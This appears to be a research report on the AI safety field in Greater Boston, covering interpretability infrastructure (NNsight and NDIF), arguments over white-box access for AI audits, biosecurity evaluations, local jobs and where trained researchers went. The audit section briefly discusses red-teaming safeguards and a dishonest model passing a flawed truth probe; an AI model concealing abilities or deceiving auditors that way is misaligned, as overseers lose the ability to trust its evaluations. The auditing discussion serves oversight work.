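Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) reviewed 184 interpretability papers in *NNsight and NDIF*. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge, although much better models were free to download. Their system lets many researchers share one copy of a large model. Researchers use the NNsight software, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that Bau directs, runs the model.

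An experiment goes through these steps:

1. The researcher writes a few lines of ordinary Python that name a model, a prompt, and the places where the experiment should read or change activations. In one example, the prompt is "The truth is the," and the code sets three neurons in the seventeenth layer of an 8-billion-parameter model to 10. Nothing runs yet.
2. NNsight converts the code into an "intervention graph," a description of the extra operations and where they connect to the model's own. A "getter" takes a value out of the model's computation, and a "setter" puts a value back in. A setter may not alter anything that its own getter depends on, since that would create a loop.
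3. Adding `remote=True` to the code sends the graph to NDIF as a text file.
4. NDIF runs the prompt through a copy of the model that is already in memory, and carries out the researcher's operations along the way. If the model is spread over several machines, each one gets the whole graph.
5. The researcher gets back only the values that the code marked for saving. In the example, the model now completes the sentence with "lie" instead of "truth."

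The researcher does not need to download the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested the system with a standard experiment on models of up to 66 billion parameters. Larger models took longer to load on a university cluster, while the wait on NDIF was negligible because the model was already running. Sending the experiment over the network added a roughly constant delay, so NDIF was faster for models with 3 billion parameters or more. It also did much better than Petals, an earlier system for sharing models, when the experiment changed activations, because Petals had to send the activations to the researcher's computer and back.

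Anthropic had built a similar system for its own staff in 2021, but it let users run any code they liked, so each user needed a separate copy of the model. NDIF's restricted format lets users safely share a copy. Its largest model is Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, according to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*.

That model is large, but it came out in 2024. NDIF cannot host the systems that most worry safety researchers, because their developers keep the weights secret. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that a company could run the same software on its own machines and let outsiders submit experiments. This is technically feasible, but the company would decide whether to do it.

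### What an auditor needs to see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) discusses whether companies should have to allow something of this kind. It has 21 authors, including Hadfield-Menell and Tegmark from MIT and Bau from Northeastern. Carson Ezell, who shared first authorship with Casper, was a Harvard undergraduate and a member of AISST.

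Outside auditors can usually only question a system and read its answers. Casper and colleagues argue that this is not enough to establish whether a system is safe, and that auditors should also have "white-box" and "outside-the-box" access. The table gives the main differences between these kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor receives | What the auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The system's answers to the auditor's questions | That it fails in a particular case, but not that it never fails |
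| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to train the model further | Whether stronger attacks succeed, what the model represents internally, and whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it |
| Outside-the-box | Training data and information about how the developer built the system | Where a failure comes from, and whether the test questions were in the training data |

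Gradients show how each small change to an input would affect a model's output. An auditor can use them to work toward the input most likely to produce a forbidden answer, but without them has to rely on trial and error.

Guessing at questions can miss rare failures. If an auditor tries 10,000 questions and finds no failures, the true failure rate on questions of that sort could still, statistically, be as high as about 3 in 10,000. With a million conversations a day, that would allow 300 failures daily. The estimate also assumes that users ask the same sort of questions as the auditor, but people trying to misuse the system will not.

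*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a case for black-box access, where the auditor only queries the AI system. Anyone can do this repeatedly, the results reflect how the system behaves in practice, and the auditor doesn't need to know how it works inside. Stronger access also brings risks, such as stolen weights. The paper concludes that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, since a minimum can be insufficient. The disagreement is mostly about how often the extra access is worth the risk.

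An approach like NDIF's could reduce that risk, because an auditor could run experiments on the activations without holding the weights. The experiments on truth are a reason to be cautious about how much white-box access would achieve at present. An auditor who thought a probe detected true statements, when it actually detected commonly believed ones, could confidently clear a dishonest system. Retraining a model to see whether a dangerous ability comes back does not require interpreting anything, so it may be the more dependable use of the access. Hadfield-Menell's group pursued this approach further in a 2025 paper, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*.

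### The AI Risk Repository

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's best-known product is the AI Risk Repository, a free database meant to help people decide which dangers to check for when auditing a system. Its compilers extract each risk from published frameworks and papers that list the risks of AI, rather than adding their own. They sort the results under common taxonomies so that readers can compare how different lists cover a topic such as privacy. Experts then help decide which risks are the most pressing.

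The database now has more than 1,600 risks from more than 65 sources, an average of about 25 each. These probably represent far fewer than 1,600 different dangers. The initiative describes the frameworks as overlapping, and most lists of AI risks are likely to mention discrimination or misuse by criminals. The number of entries on a subject therefore measures how often people write about it. It is a poor guide to how likely or severe the harm is, and a new danger might have one entry or none.

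The team has added related databases, including one that classifies incidents in which AI has caused harm and one that maps laws to the risks they address. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports more than 370,000 website users and over 360 citations, including in the International AI Safety Reports of 2025 and 2026. A company writing its first risk policy will probably find a categorized list of risks that others have identified more useful than any single experiment.

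### The groups as employers

Bau's lab gives the best idea of the jobs such a group offers. The table combines information from his CV, the NDIF staff list and the acknowledgments in the NNsight paper. Its student and postdoc counts include people who have left.

| Post | People | How long it lasts | Known sources of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 1 | Indefinitely, with tenure | Northeastern |
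| NDIF staff | 4 | The grant ends in April 2028 | National Science Foundation |
| Postdoc | 7 | Usually a few years | Open Philanthropy, Zuckerman fellowship |
| PhD student | 11 | Usually five years or more | Open Philanthropy, for at least four |

In a little over four years, one professor has taken on 18 trainees. One of the seven postdocs was not due to start until October 2026, and three have already left for other jobs, one as a professor at Boston University. Almost all of the 18 will eventually need a job outside the lab, as is normal in academic science, where each professor trains many more people than will ever replace him. A city that adds university groups will therefore add trainees much faster than permanent jobs, unless nearby companies or nonprofits hire them.

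The four NDIF posts are for a principal software engineer, two research software engineers and a technical outreach manager. The principal engineer, Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman, trained in Boston, where he wrote his master's thesis under Bau, and stayed. These jobs mainly support other people's research, so they are more like CBAI's research manager jobs than professorships. They also depend on the grant continuing.

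The acknowledgments also show that Open Philanthropy paid for research in Boston as well as reading groups and offices. It supported Bau, Marks and four of the PhD students, all of whom were already working full time on the internals of language models.

The largest sum came from the government's National Science Foundation (NSF), which awarded Northeastern $9 million for NDIF, according to Khoury College of Computer Sciences' *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI*. In announcing the grant, NSF quoted Bau on how little anyone understands about why large language models work so well, and stressed ethical and responsible development. But the grant is for research computing in general, and biologists and linguists can use NDIF as freely as safety researchers.

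NSF funds NDIF in installments. It committed $1.6 million in May 2024 and a total of $6.2 million by August 2025, according to federal award data on HigherGov, leaving about $2.8 million of the announced award uncommitted. NDIF's funding grew in 2025 even as the federal government froze or canceled many research grants, including a large number at Harvard. The government could still cut NDIF's funding, and it would be hard to replace several million dollars with grants from the foundations that usually fund AI safety work in Boston.

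NDIF runs on computers at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois, not in Boston. In NCSA's announcement of funding for that system, *NSF Awards Additional $9.8 Million for Delta, DeltaAI*, one of the center's directors said that most academic AI researchers had no way to work routinely with models of hundreds of billions of parameters. NDIF has made this easier for experiments on existing models. It does much less for a student who wants to train a large model from scratch or study one that a company keeps private. Such a student has a practical reason, apart from salary, to prefer a job at an AI company.

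People whom MIT does not employ, or employs only as students, do much of the work at the MIT AI Risk Initiative. Beyond its core team, the initiative lists undergraduates, volunteers and outside collaborators, and at least seven current or former contributors came through CBAI. Two of those seven, Spencer Michaels and Catherine Simons, are also listed as research fellows at MIT FutureTech, so adding CBAI's fellows to FutureTech's researchers would count them twice. FutureTech also lists at least five postdocs, but it is a center for the economics of computing, and many of them may not work on AI safety.

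Places in these groups are hard to get. Hadfield-Menell asks prospective PhD students not to email him, because he cannot answer them all fairly, and directs them to an online form and the department's general admissions process. Professorships are even scarcer, and an appointment can last for decades. It is rare to earn a doctorate in AI safety at MIT and then get a faculty job two miles away at Harvard, as Casper recently did.

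## Local employers and the shared office in Harvard Square

Almost everyone who trains in a university lab eventually needs another employer, and few employers in Greater Boston do AI safety research.

### How many people work on AI safety

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two people working half-time on safety count as one), up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research, and 500 did other work, such as policy and advocacy. The technical side had been growing by about 21% a year, and at that rate it would have reached about 730 by September 2026.

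The estimate was made by searching for organizations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web, then visiting their websites and estimating the staff of each. For organizations outside technical research, this often meant guessing what fraction of the staff worked on AI safety.

People who knew some of the organizations thought the guesses were far off. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley group listed with 10 people, put the true number at about 18. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, England, thought perhaps a quarter of its work belonged in the count of 25. The Berkeley researcher also expected the total to be too low, because many academics do safety research without calling it that or belonging to a safety organization.

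The figures for companies look low too. The technical list has 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, March 2026) gives a rough count of safety staff at AI companies and concludes that they might fit on a single transatlantic flight. That would be a few hundred people, compared with 90 on the list, although Olson may have included jobs other than research.

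### Boston's share

Four of the entries on the technical list are in Greater Boston.

| Entry | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| David Bau's interpretability group, Northeastern | 12 |
| Algorithmic Alignment Group, MIT | 10 |
| Max Tegmark's group, MIT | 5 |
| AI Safety Student Team, Harvard | 5 |
| Total | 32 |

These 32 people are about 5% of the technical total and 3% of the whole field. The list also has 15 people under "Cambridge," which refers to the one in England, and four at the University of Massachusetts in Amherst, in the western part of the state. None of the policy and advocacy organizations is clearly based in Boston. The Future of Life Institute is listed with 10 people, most of whom probably work outside the Boston area. A few researchers are listed individually, without a location, and one or two of them could live in the area.

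The 5% could easily be wrong by a factor of nearly two. If the list missed as many people in the Boston groups as it apparently did at the Berkeley center, the 32 would become 58, or 9% of the technical total if every other entry was right. If the four companies really had 300 safety researchers between them, Boston's share would fall to about 4%.

Even 4% would be a respectable share for one metropolitan area, but the list counts people in training together with people in jobs, and nearly all of the 32 in Boston are in training. The three university groups consist mostly of PhD students and postdocs, and the fourth entry is a student group. Only the three professors in the table clearly have lasting research jobs. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has 31 people on the same list, about as many as all four Boston entries combined.

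MATS, the mentoring program, may produce a better count. In the spring of 2026 it paid a contractor to find every organization in the field and estimate its headcount and spending, mostly from public information. According to the contractor's notes, *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026), MATS would probably publish the results later in the year. It does not seem to have done so yet, and the notes do not indicate whether the data include locations.

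The notes explain why such counts go wrong. The contractor found Nick Fitz in a senior position at four organizations, because he had funded many of them and often took an advisory role. Adding up staff lists would count him four times and leave out the contractor. People can also be counted more than once in Cambridge, where CBAI and the student groups share people.

Organizations that work on AI only part of the time are another problem. The contractor mentions a program for young researchers that also covers climate and global health and puts perhaps 10–25% of its effort into AI. The 2025 list leaves out an important Boston employer of this kind.

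### SecureBio

SecureBio is a nonprofit in Cambridge that tries to prevent catastrophic pandemics. In comments to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, it described itself as affiliated with Sculpting Evolution, an MIT research group. It had expanded its technical team because AI was improving quickly, and wanted to find out how people might misuse AI in biology. It was most concerned about large language models, but it also asked the agency to cover biological design tools, which are AI systems built for biology. Most of its jobs are in person in Cambridge, according to its *Work with us*.

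It makes sense to include SecureBio's AI team, but not the rest of the organization, because the team tests AI models to study how they could help with biological weapons, one of the three harms that AISST names in its mission. Some people would call this work biosecurity instead of AI safety.

SecureBio's *AI and Biotechnology Risks* divides the team's work into measurement and mitigation. Good measurements let an AI company decide in advance how capable a model may become before it needs extra protection. Mitigation could mean making a model harder to trick into answering dangerous questions, or "unlearning," which removes the dangerous knowledge from it. Stephen Casper has written papers at MIT on whether unlearning works, so SecureBio has potential collaborators nearby.

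One of the measurements is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025. It covers three kinds of knowledge. Fundamental knowledge is what textbooks teach. Tacit knowledge is what people learn by doing laboratory work and seldom write down, such as why a procedure keeps failing when every step looks right. Visual knowledge is the ability to interpret what one sees, such as telling whether the cells in a photograph are infected or have died of something else.

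Pannu (2025) told Congress in December 2025 that some language models now outperform expert virologists on this test. Models had already beaten experts on difficult written questions in biology and other sciences. The virology result is more worrying because anyone can look up a published method, but acquiring the practical knowledge to make it work used to require years in a laboratory or a colleague willing to help.

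A high score still does not show that a beginner with a chatbot could produce a virus. The beginner would need materials, equipment and manual skill, and might not know which questions to ask. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that a central aim of SecureBio's work in 2025 was to go beyond testing whether a model knows biology and find out whether it meaningfully increases what a user could do.

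Mueller and Donoughe also report that SecureBio's AI team tripled in 2025, adding to its experts in virology, machine learning, software and policy. They do not give the team's size, so it could have grown from three people to nine, for example, or from six to eighteen. Either way, SecureBio is probably the largest employer of AI safety researchers in Greater Boston outside the universities.

### AI companies

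Anthropic has also grown quickly in Cambridge. Stirm Group's *These AI startups just made a major bet on Boston's tech talent*, an undated copy of an article from around the start of 2026, found more than 25 Anthropic employees in Massachusetts on LinkedIn. Several had recently finished PhDs at MIT or Harvard. Most developed technology, and one senior employee led two teams building new interfaces and abilities for Anthropic's products. By September 2026 the company had about 50 people at a shared office in Central Square, according to Cambridge Day.

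Anthropic's vacancies give some idea of who its local staff are. In April 2026, its *Join our team* page listed alignment research posts in San Francisco and London, and interpretability posts in San Francisco. Five posts could be based in Boston: one selling to state and local governments, one looking after customers, and three helping customers use the company's models. A post for a biological safety researcher was in San Francisco or New York, although SecureBio's specialists are in Cambridge.

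Vacancies don't show where a company's current staff live, and some alignment researchers could have persuaded their managers to let them work from Cambridge, though probably not many. According to SFist's *Anthropic Signs Lease For Entire 27-Story Downtown Tower* (2026), Anthropic had 2,500 employees in January 2026, 1,300 of them in the Bay Area, and had just leased a whole San Francisco tower with more than 17 times the space of its new Cambridge office. The 2025 estimate of 40 technical safety researchers would be 1.6% of those employees. At that rate, about one of the 50 people in Cambridge would be a technical safety researcher, or four if the estimate is five times too low.

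OpenAI does not seem to have an office in Boston, but it has employed at least one person there, Boaz Barak, who worked for the company while he was a professor at Harvard. Its largest office outside San Francisco is in the Seattle area, where its new Bellevue space has room for up to 1,400 people, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *OpenAI opens new Bellevue, WA offices*.

Older technology companies are much bigger locally. Google and Amazon each employ several thousand people in Massachusetts, according to Stirm Group, and Cambridge Day (2023) mentions IBM Research and a joint MIT-IBM laboratory among the AI groups in Kendall Square. Some of these people may well work on safety, but it is unclear how many, so the count below leaves them out and could be too low by a good number.

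### A rough count of the jobs

The table estimates how many people in Greater Boston have a lasting job doing AI safety research. The numbers for SecureBio and Anthropic are guesses based on the evidence above.

| Employer | Low | High | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, Harvard and Northeastern (professors) | 4 | 7 | Some study AI safety for only part of their time |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative (core team) | 5 | 8 | Three also have posts in Australia |
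| SecureBio (AI team) | 6 | 20 | SecureBio has not published the team's size |
| Anthropic (Cambridge office) | 0 | 5 | Most of the staff seem to work on products or with customers |
| Total | 15 | 40 | |

The low figure for professors includes Hadfield-Menell, Tegmark, Bau and Casper, and the high figure adds Wattenberg, Viégas and Barak. Some people at the MIT AI Risk Initiative may be on short contracts, which would lower the total.

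Other people have lasting jobs that support research but don't mainly involve doing it. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) may have 17 employees, and Bau's computing service for other researchers has four. Counting these people would raise both the low and high totals by about 20. CBAI is growing, and it said in a job advertisement that it planned to quadruple its team in 2026.

Remote workers should be counted separately because their employers could move the jobs at any time, but there is no basis for estimating how many there are. Anthropic allows its AI safety research fellows to work from anywhere in the United States, and it did the same for a job investigating abuse of its models. The fellowship is temporary, so it would not add to the total.

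Boston employs few safety researchers, even if the true number is somewhat above 40. CBAI's fellowship alone was due to have 30 people in the summer of 2026. If they had all wanted to stay, they would have needed about as many lasting research jobs as the area already had, and most of those were taken.

### The office proposed in 2025

In March 2025 two organizers tried to find out whether Boston could fill a shared office for people working on AI safety. *Interested in working from a new Boston AI Safety Hub?* (Topaz and Covarrubias, 2025) described a space next to Harvard's campus, a two-minute walk from the subway. Their models were the shared offices Constellation, in Berkeley, and LISA, in London, which rent space to safety organizations and let researchers from different employers work side by side.

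The office had 24 rooms, most of them private, with 20 desks in the rooms and 16 more in the open areas. It also had a large conference room, ten phone booths, a shower, and more than 75 real plants. The building also housed a comedy club and, downstairs from the office, a climbing gym. Organizations would probably pay standard rates, while academics and people with little money would get more flexible terms.

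Topaz and Covarrubias mainly wanted professionals, including policy and operations staff, who lived in New England or were willing to move there. They expected students and professors to use the office too. They also hoped to attract fully remote organizations and thought the space would suit a research fellowship. People could probably move in by late summer or early autumn, but the organizers had not committed to a lease and would base their decision partly on how many people were interested.

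The office had 36 desks, which is close to the highest estimate of the number of lasting research jobs in the area. Most people in those jobs already had a desk at a university or with their employer, so the office depended on remote workers, newcomers, students and fellows.

It is unclear whether anyone leased the space. Topaz and Covarrubias do not seem to have announced a decision. Their proposal does not mention CBAI, but CBAI may well have taken some or all of the space later, since its own office is also two minutes from the Harvard Square station. By the summer of 2026, CBAI had three offices in Harvard Square, two in one building and the third about a tenth of a mile away, according to *Sites Manager*, its advertisement for someone to look after them from September. It shared space with other tenants.

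These details don't prove a connection between the 2025 proposal and CBAI's offices. Harvard Square is small, so many buildings are two minutes from the station, and many offices have plants. An advertisement from earlier in 2026, copied in Teal's *Fellowship Operations Associate*, mentions a single Harvard Square office. CBAI may have expanded between the two advertisements, or the earlier one may have meant only the office where the fellows worked. One of the three offices could also be the student office that HAIST opened in 2022. The proposal and CBAI's offices are best treated as separate until someone involved confirms a connection.

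### Whether a hub creates jobs

People who want more shared offices usually expect them to lead to new employers. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* makes this argument for cities in general. Someone with a good idea for an organization may be unable to move to San Francisco or London, and may not get far working alone at home. In a shared office, that person could meet possible colleagues, get advice and rent a room for the first few employees. If the organization survives, its jobs give other people a reason to stay in the city. An office can also house a local team for an organization based elsewhere.

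The argument is strongest for people in mid-career. A recent graduate can move across the country for a job fairly easily, but someone with children in school and a working partner often cannot. The essay also argues that a field concentrated in a few places is prone to groupthink. Its example is Britain and the Bay Area, where safety researchers have developed different priorities and improve each other's work by arguing about them.

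The essay acknowledges that only a few people could run a hub well, and that they could be doing other useful work instead. A hub also needs a community to fill it, but the community may need a hub to grow. Shared offices are expensive, although the essay considers money less of a problem in AI safety than elsewhere. For comparison, Open Philanthropy recommended $143,751 to rent an office just for MAIA.

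The most serious objection is that safety researchers may be more useful in one place. The field has few senior people who can supervise beginners or judge whether a new research plan is sound. If ten of them work in one building in Berkeley, a junior researcher there who is stuck can ask whichever one knows the subject. If two of the ten move to Boston, people there gain two advisers, who may not know the subject, and everyone in Berkeley gets less help from those two.

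How much this matters depends on who would use the hub. If a biologist who will never leave Boston joins a safety organization in Cambridge, the field gains a researcher without drawing one away from Berkeley. A 23-year-old who would otherwise have gone to Berkeley might learn less by staying. Most people who train through the student groups and CBAI are closer to the second case, so the best argument for a hub applies less to them than to engineers and scientists who already have careers in the area.

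Opinions differ on whether Boston already has a hub. The essay gives the city an "honorable mention" and seems to include it among those with some kind of shared office. A reader replied that a Boston hub was long overdue. CBAI's offices already do much of what the essay recommends for a hub, but it is unclear whether any new research organization has started there.

SecureBio had a good reason to be in Cambridge whether or not there was a shared office for AI safety, because it has ties to an MIT research group and the city has many biologists. A hub might help someone start a similar organization, but the founder would still need a subject in which Boston has experts that Berkeley lacks. That advantage is harder to find in general research on language models.

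## Where the people trained in Boston went to work

Of nine people who led or helped organize the Boston student groups, seven have since worked elsewhere: five in the San Francisco Bay Area, one in Washington and one in Britain. It is less clear where the other two have worked. Some of the seven left for only a few months, and one first took a research post in Boston.

### The organizers

Xander Davies, who co-founded HAIST and CBAI, studied computer science at Harvard and then joined the founding team of the UK AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. He set up a team there that attacks AI models' safeguards to find weaknesses, according to OATML's profile *Xander Davies*. He began a PhD in 2024 at OATML, a machine learning group at Oxford. He leads the institute's red teaming group alongside the PhD, according to MATS's *Xander Davies*.

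Sam Marks stayed in Boston longer. He writes in *Samuel Marks*, an old page on Harvard's website, that he received his doctorate in pure mathematics in May 2023 and became a postdoc with David Bau at Northeastern. By autumn 2024 he was at Anthropic. He now leads its Cognitive Oversight team, which works on honesty and on auditing whether models are aligned, according to MATS's page *Sam Marks*.

Two others went to work for the groups' main funder, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Trevor Levin joined in June 2023 to make grants on US AI policy, according to Coefficient Giving's *Trevor Levin*. His Effective Altruism Forum profile, under the name levin, lists his location as Washington. Max Nadeau, a Harvard graduate who had organized training programs for new safety researchers, joined that October and works on technical AI safety grants, according to Coefficient Giving's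 *Max Nadeau*, which does not give his city.

Levin still had an unpaid role at CBAI in 2024, when Open Philanthropy made its largest known grant there. The grant came from a different program than his, so the overlap is not evidence that he influenced it, but it does show how closely the students were connected to their funder.

Three later leaders of AISST also went to work in the Bay Area. Naomi Bashkansky, its director of technical programs, joined OpenAI in January 2025. She appears to have written *Announcing OpenAI's alignment research blog*, whose author was surprised on arriving to find so much safety research there. Gabriel Wu, who directed AISST, is an alignment researcher at OpenAI, according to MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team*. His deputy, Nikola Jurković, interned at METR in 2024, where he tested how well AI models could act on their own. METR does not list him among its current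 technical staff, so he may have left.

Kuhan Jeyapragasan's main occupation is unclear, since being CBAI's president took up only an hour of his week in 2024.

### Seventeen careers

The table covers the nine organizers and other people from the student groups and university labs. A question mark means the location is a guess based on where the employer has most of its safety researchers.

| Person | Role in Boston | Later post | Place | Date |
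|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xander Davies | Co-founder of HAIST and CBAI | UK AI Safety Institute | Britain | By 2024 |
| Sam Marks | Adapted the introductory fellowship | Anthropic, after a Northeastern postdoc | Bay Area (?) | By 2024 |
| Trevor Levin | Co-founder of CBAI | Open Philanthropy | Washington | June 2023 |
| Max Nadeau | Harvard student and organizer | Open Philanthropy | Unclear | October 2023 |
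| Kuhan Jeyapragasan | Co-founder of CBAI | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Eric Michaud | Ran a MAIA reading group | Goodfire (residency) | Bay Area | Summer 2025 |
| Naomi Bashkansky | AISST technical director | OpenAI | Bay Area | January 2025 |
| Gabriel Wu | AISST director | OpenAI | Bay Area | By 2026 |
| Nikola Jurković | AISST deputy director | METR (internship) | Bay Area | 2024 |
| Luke Bailey | AISST member | Stanford (PhD) | Bay Area | 2024 |
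| Eddie Zhang | AISST member | OpenAI, on leave from a Harvard PhD | Bay Area (?) | By 2024 |
| Benjamin Edelman | AISST member | US AI Safety Institute (fellowship) | Washington area | 2024 |
| Subhash Kantamneni | Master's student with Max Tegmark | Berkeley (accepted for a PhD) | Bay Area | 2025 |
| Stephen Casper | PhD student at MIT | Harvard (professor) | Cambridge | By 2026 |
| Claudio Mayrink Verdun | AISST member, Harvard postdoc | CBAI (research manager) | Cambridge | 2025 or later |
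| Kaivu | MAIA strategy director | MIT (master's) | Cambridge | Unclear |
| Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman | Master's student with David Bau | Northeastern (software engineer) | Boston | By 2024 |

Bailey, Zhang and Edelman are in the table because AISST described what they were doing in 2024. SCAI's *Subhash Kantamneni* (2025), a contributor's profile for a conference in Singapore, describes Kantamneni's plans, which he may have changed since. A copy of Michaud's CV lists a residency at Goodfire, an interpretability company in San Francisco.

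Eight of the 17 went to the Bay Area, four stayed in Greater Boston or returned to it, two went to Washington and one went to Britain. The locations of the other two are unclear. The Bay Area accounts for 53% of the 15 whose location is known or probable, and Greater Boston for 27%.

But many of these posts are themselves training. Of the eight people in the Bay Area, Bailey and Kantamneni moved there for a PhD or planned to, Jurković was an intern, and Michaud had a summer residency. That leaves three with apparently lasting research jobs at Anthropic and OpenAI, plus Zhang, who was on leave from his degree and may not have been working on safety. Of the four in Boston, only Casper clearly has a lasting research job. Kaivu was about to become a student again, Verdun's job at CBAI is to support fellows' research, and Fiotto-Kaufman's depends on a grant that ends in 2028. Counting only lasting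 research jobs, the Bay Area leads Boston by three or four to one, but a few more careers could easily change that ratio.

### Who is missing from the table

People who join well-known employers are much easier to find. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute mentor for MATS, which publishes their biographies, often with a line about a student group at Harvard. A former member who took a job at a bank or a small software company has no reason to mention a reading group from sophomore year. Most people who took the introductory fellowship can't be traced this way.

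The nine organizers are a somewhat better sample than the other eight people, because they were chosen for what they did in Boston, before anyone looked at where they went. None of the nine is known to have a lasting research job in the area now. But the sample is small and leaves out other organizers, including HAIST's co-founder, Fiona Pollack.

Another way to limit the bias is to take a list that already exists and follow everyone on it. AISST's account of its members' research in the summer of 2024 names 16 people. At that time their situations were as follows:

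- Eight had places at Harvard: six undergraduates, one PhD student and one postdoc.
- One, Zhang, was on leave from Harvard at OpenAI.
- Three had left for Anthropic, Stanford and the US AI Safety Institute, or were about to.
- Four had no current post listed. At least two of them had just graduated from Harvard.

Everyone on the list had published something, so it favors people likely to continue in research. It still makes the flow out of Boston look smaller than a list of famous alumni would, mainly because half of the group had not finished yet. All three who had moved on, or were about to, were leaving the area. Repeating the exercise now would give a much more useful answer, because five of the six undergraduates should have graduated.

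The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) provides less evidence about where its fellows went. In an advertisement for research managers, it reports that "some of our fellows have joined Goodfire and Redwood Research," both in the Bay Area, but gives no names or numbers. Its first cohort had at most 15 people. CBAI does not report where the other fellows went.

Goodfire may have become a regular destination. Its research list includes a September 2025 paper led by Michaud and a November 2025 paper led by Ekdeep Singh Lubana, an AISST member, though neither listing proves that the lead author was an employee.

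According to the same advertisement, CBAI will judge managers by what their fellows achieve, such as publishing papers and getting positions "at top labs." Few of those positions are in Boston, so a manager can succeed by this measure even if most of the fellows leave the city.

### People who stayed or came back

Casper has the clearest path back into a Boston research job. He worked with a Harvard lab and with the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley before his PhD at MIT, his residency in Britain and his Harvard professorship, according to SCAI's *Stephen Casper* (2025). A Vitalik Buterin fellowship from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) supported his PhD research, so some of FLI's money eventually paid for safety research in the city where FLI started.

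According to ERA Fellowship's *Our Fellows*, Kaivu, who was strategy director of MAIA, finished a degree in mathematics and computer science at MIT, took a research fellowship with ERA, a program in Cambridge, England, and was due to return to MIT for a master's. The master's would postpone his choice of where to work, and he may well have left the area after finishing it.

Steven Byrnes has stayed in the area for longer. He was a physicist at Draper, a nonprofit laboratory in the Boston area, until 2021, when he began working full time on the safety of artificial general intelligence. Grants paid for this work at first, and then an organization called Astera employed him, according to *Who am I?*, a page on his website. He started a year before HAIST existed, so the student groups did not train him. A count of local employers leaves out researchers like him, and mid-career people like him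 might use a shared office in Boston.

People also move from the Bay Area to Boston. Michaud came to MIT from Berkeley, where he had earned his first degree and spent the summer of 2020 as an intern at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He spent four years in Boston doing research and running his reading group, then returned to the Bay Area to work at Goodfire.

### Leaving college early

Alice Blair enrolled at MIT in 2023 and left before graduating. She told Forbes in 2025, "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI," meaning artificial general intelligence. She thought most of the ways companies might build it would end in human extinction. She became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, and had no plans to return to MIT, according to Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*, which retells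 the Forbes report.

She had apparently gone to MIT hoping to meet people who wanted to make AI safe, and was disappointed. That is a little surprising, because MAIA was a year old when she arrived. It is unclear whether she tried it.

Jurković gave Forbes a different argument for leaving college: if machines are going to take over a person's work by the end of the decade, each year spent there is a year lost from a short career. This argument does not depend on anyone dying. He thought AGI was perhaps four years away, and the automation of the whole economy five or six.

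The strength of this argument depends almost entirely on the forecast. Suppose a student in 2025 has two years of college left. If all careers end in 2031, leaving at once gives the student six years of work instead of four, so finishing the degree takes up a third of their working life. If the student can expect to work for 40 years, the same two years take up 5%, which most people would give up for a degree from MIT. A student who gives the short forecast a one-in-four chance has to weigh the risk of losing a third of their working life by staying against the risk of working for decades without the degree by leaving.

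Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, rejected the forecast. He told Forbes that AGI was "extremely unlikely" within five years because problems such as false statements and faulty reasoning remained unsolved, and he found extinction far-fetched. His five years end in August 2030, about a year after Jurković's estimate for AGI, so it is too early to tell who is right. Marcus addressed only the premise for leaving, and leaving could be a mistake even if he is wrong about the date.

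One reason is that students do not have to choose between a degree and safety work. Carson Ezell and Bashkansky both co-wrote research papers as Harvard undergraduates. A student who leaves gains the time they would have spent on courses, which is less than two full years. Students can also take leave. Zhang did this to work at OpenAI without giving up his place at Harvard, and Micah Carroll, one of Wu's colleagues at OpenAI, is on leave from a PhD at Berkeley.

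Safety employers do not seem to care much about degrees. In its call for MATS fellows, the OpenAI safety team asks for research ability, technical judgment and an interest in the subject, and does not name any qualification. Of the 18 mentors listed, only four have biographies that mention a finished PhD. This supports the advice against long doctorates that the Carnegie Mellon student heard at the Essex workshop. It gives less support to leaving college after two years, since Wu has a bachelor's degree and a master's from Harvard, and Jurković himself seems to have graduated.

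Vincent James Hooper, in an opinion post on The Times of Israel's blog site, calls these departures an "exodus" and writes of "MIT dropouts like Alice Blair" in the plural. He links to the Forbes report that Landymore also used, so the two articles are not independent evidence. Landymore also mentions that many students were leaving college to join AI startups. Their motive may be nearly the opposite of Blair's, so counting them with her would greatly exaggerate the number of students leaving out of fear. To show that there was an exodus, someone would need figures from the universities on how many students withdrew or took leave, compared with earlier years, and some record of why.

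### What the training changed

The organizers are poor evidence of whether the Boston programs change careers, because several of them were committed to AI safety before the programs began. Levin had been a research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI before he co-founded CBAI. Marks spent the summer of 2022 in MATS's first full-scale program, with five weeks online and eight in Berkeley, and taught newcomers in Boston that autumn. Michaud interned in Berkeley two years before MAIA.

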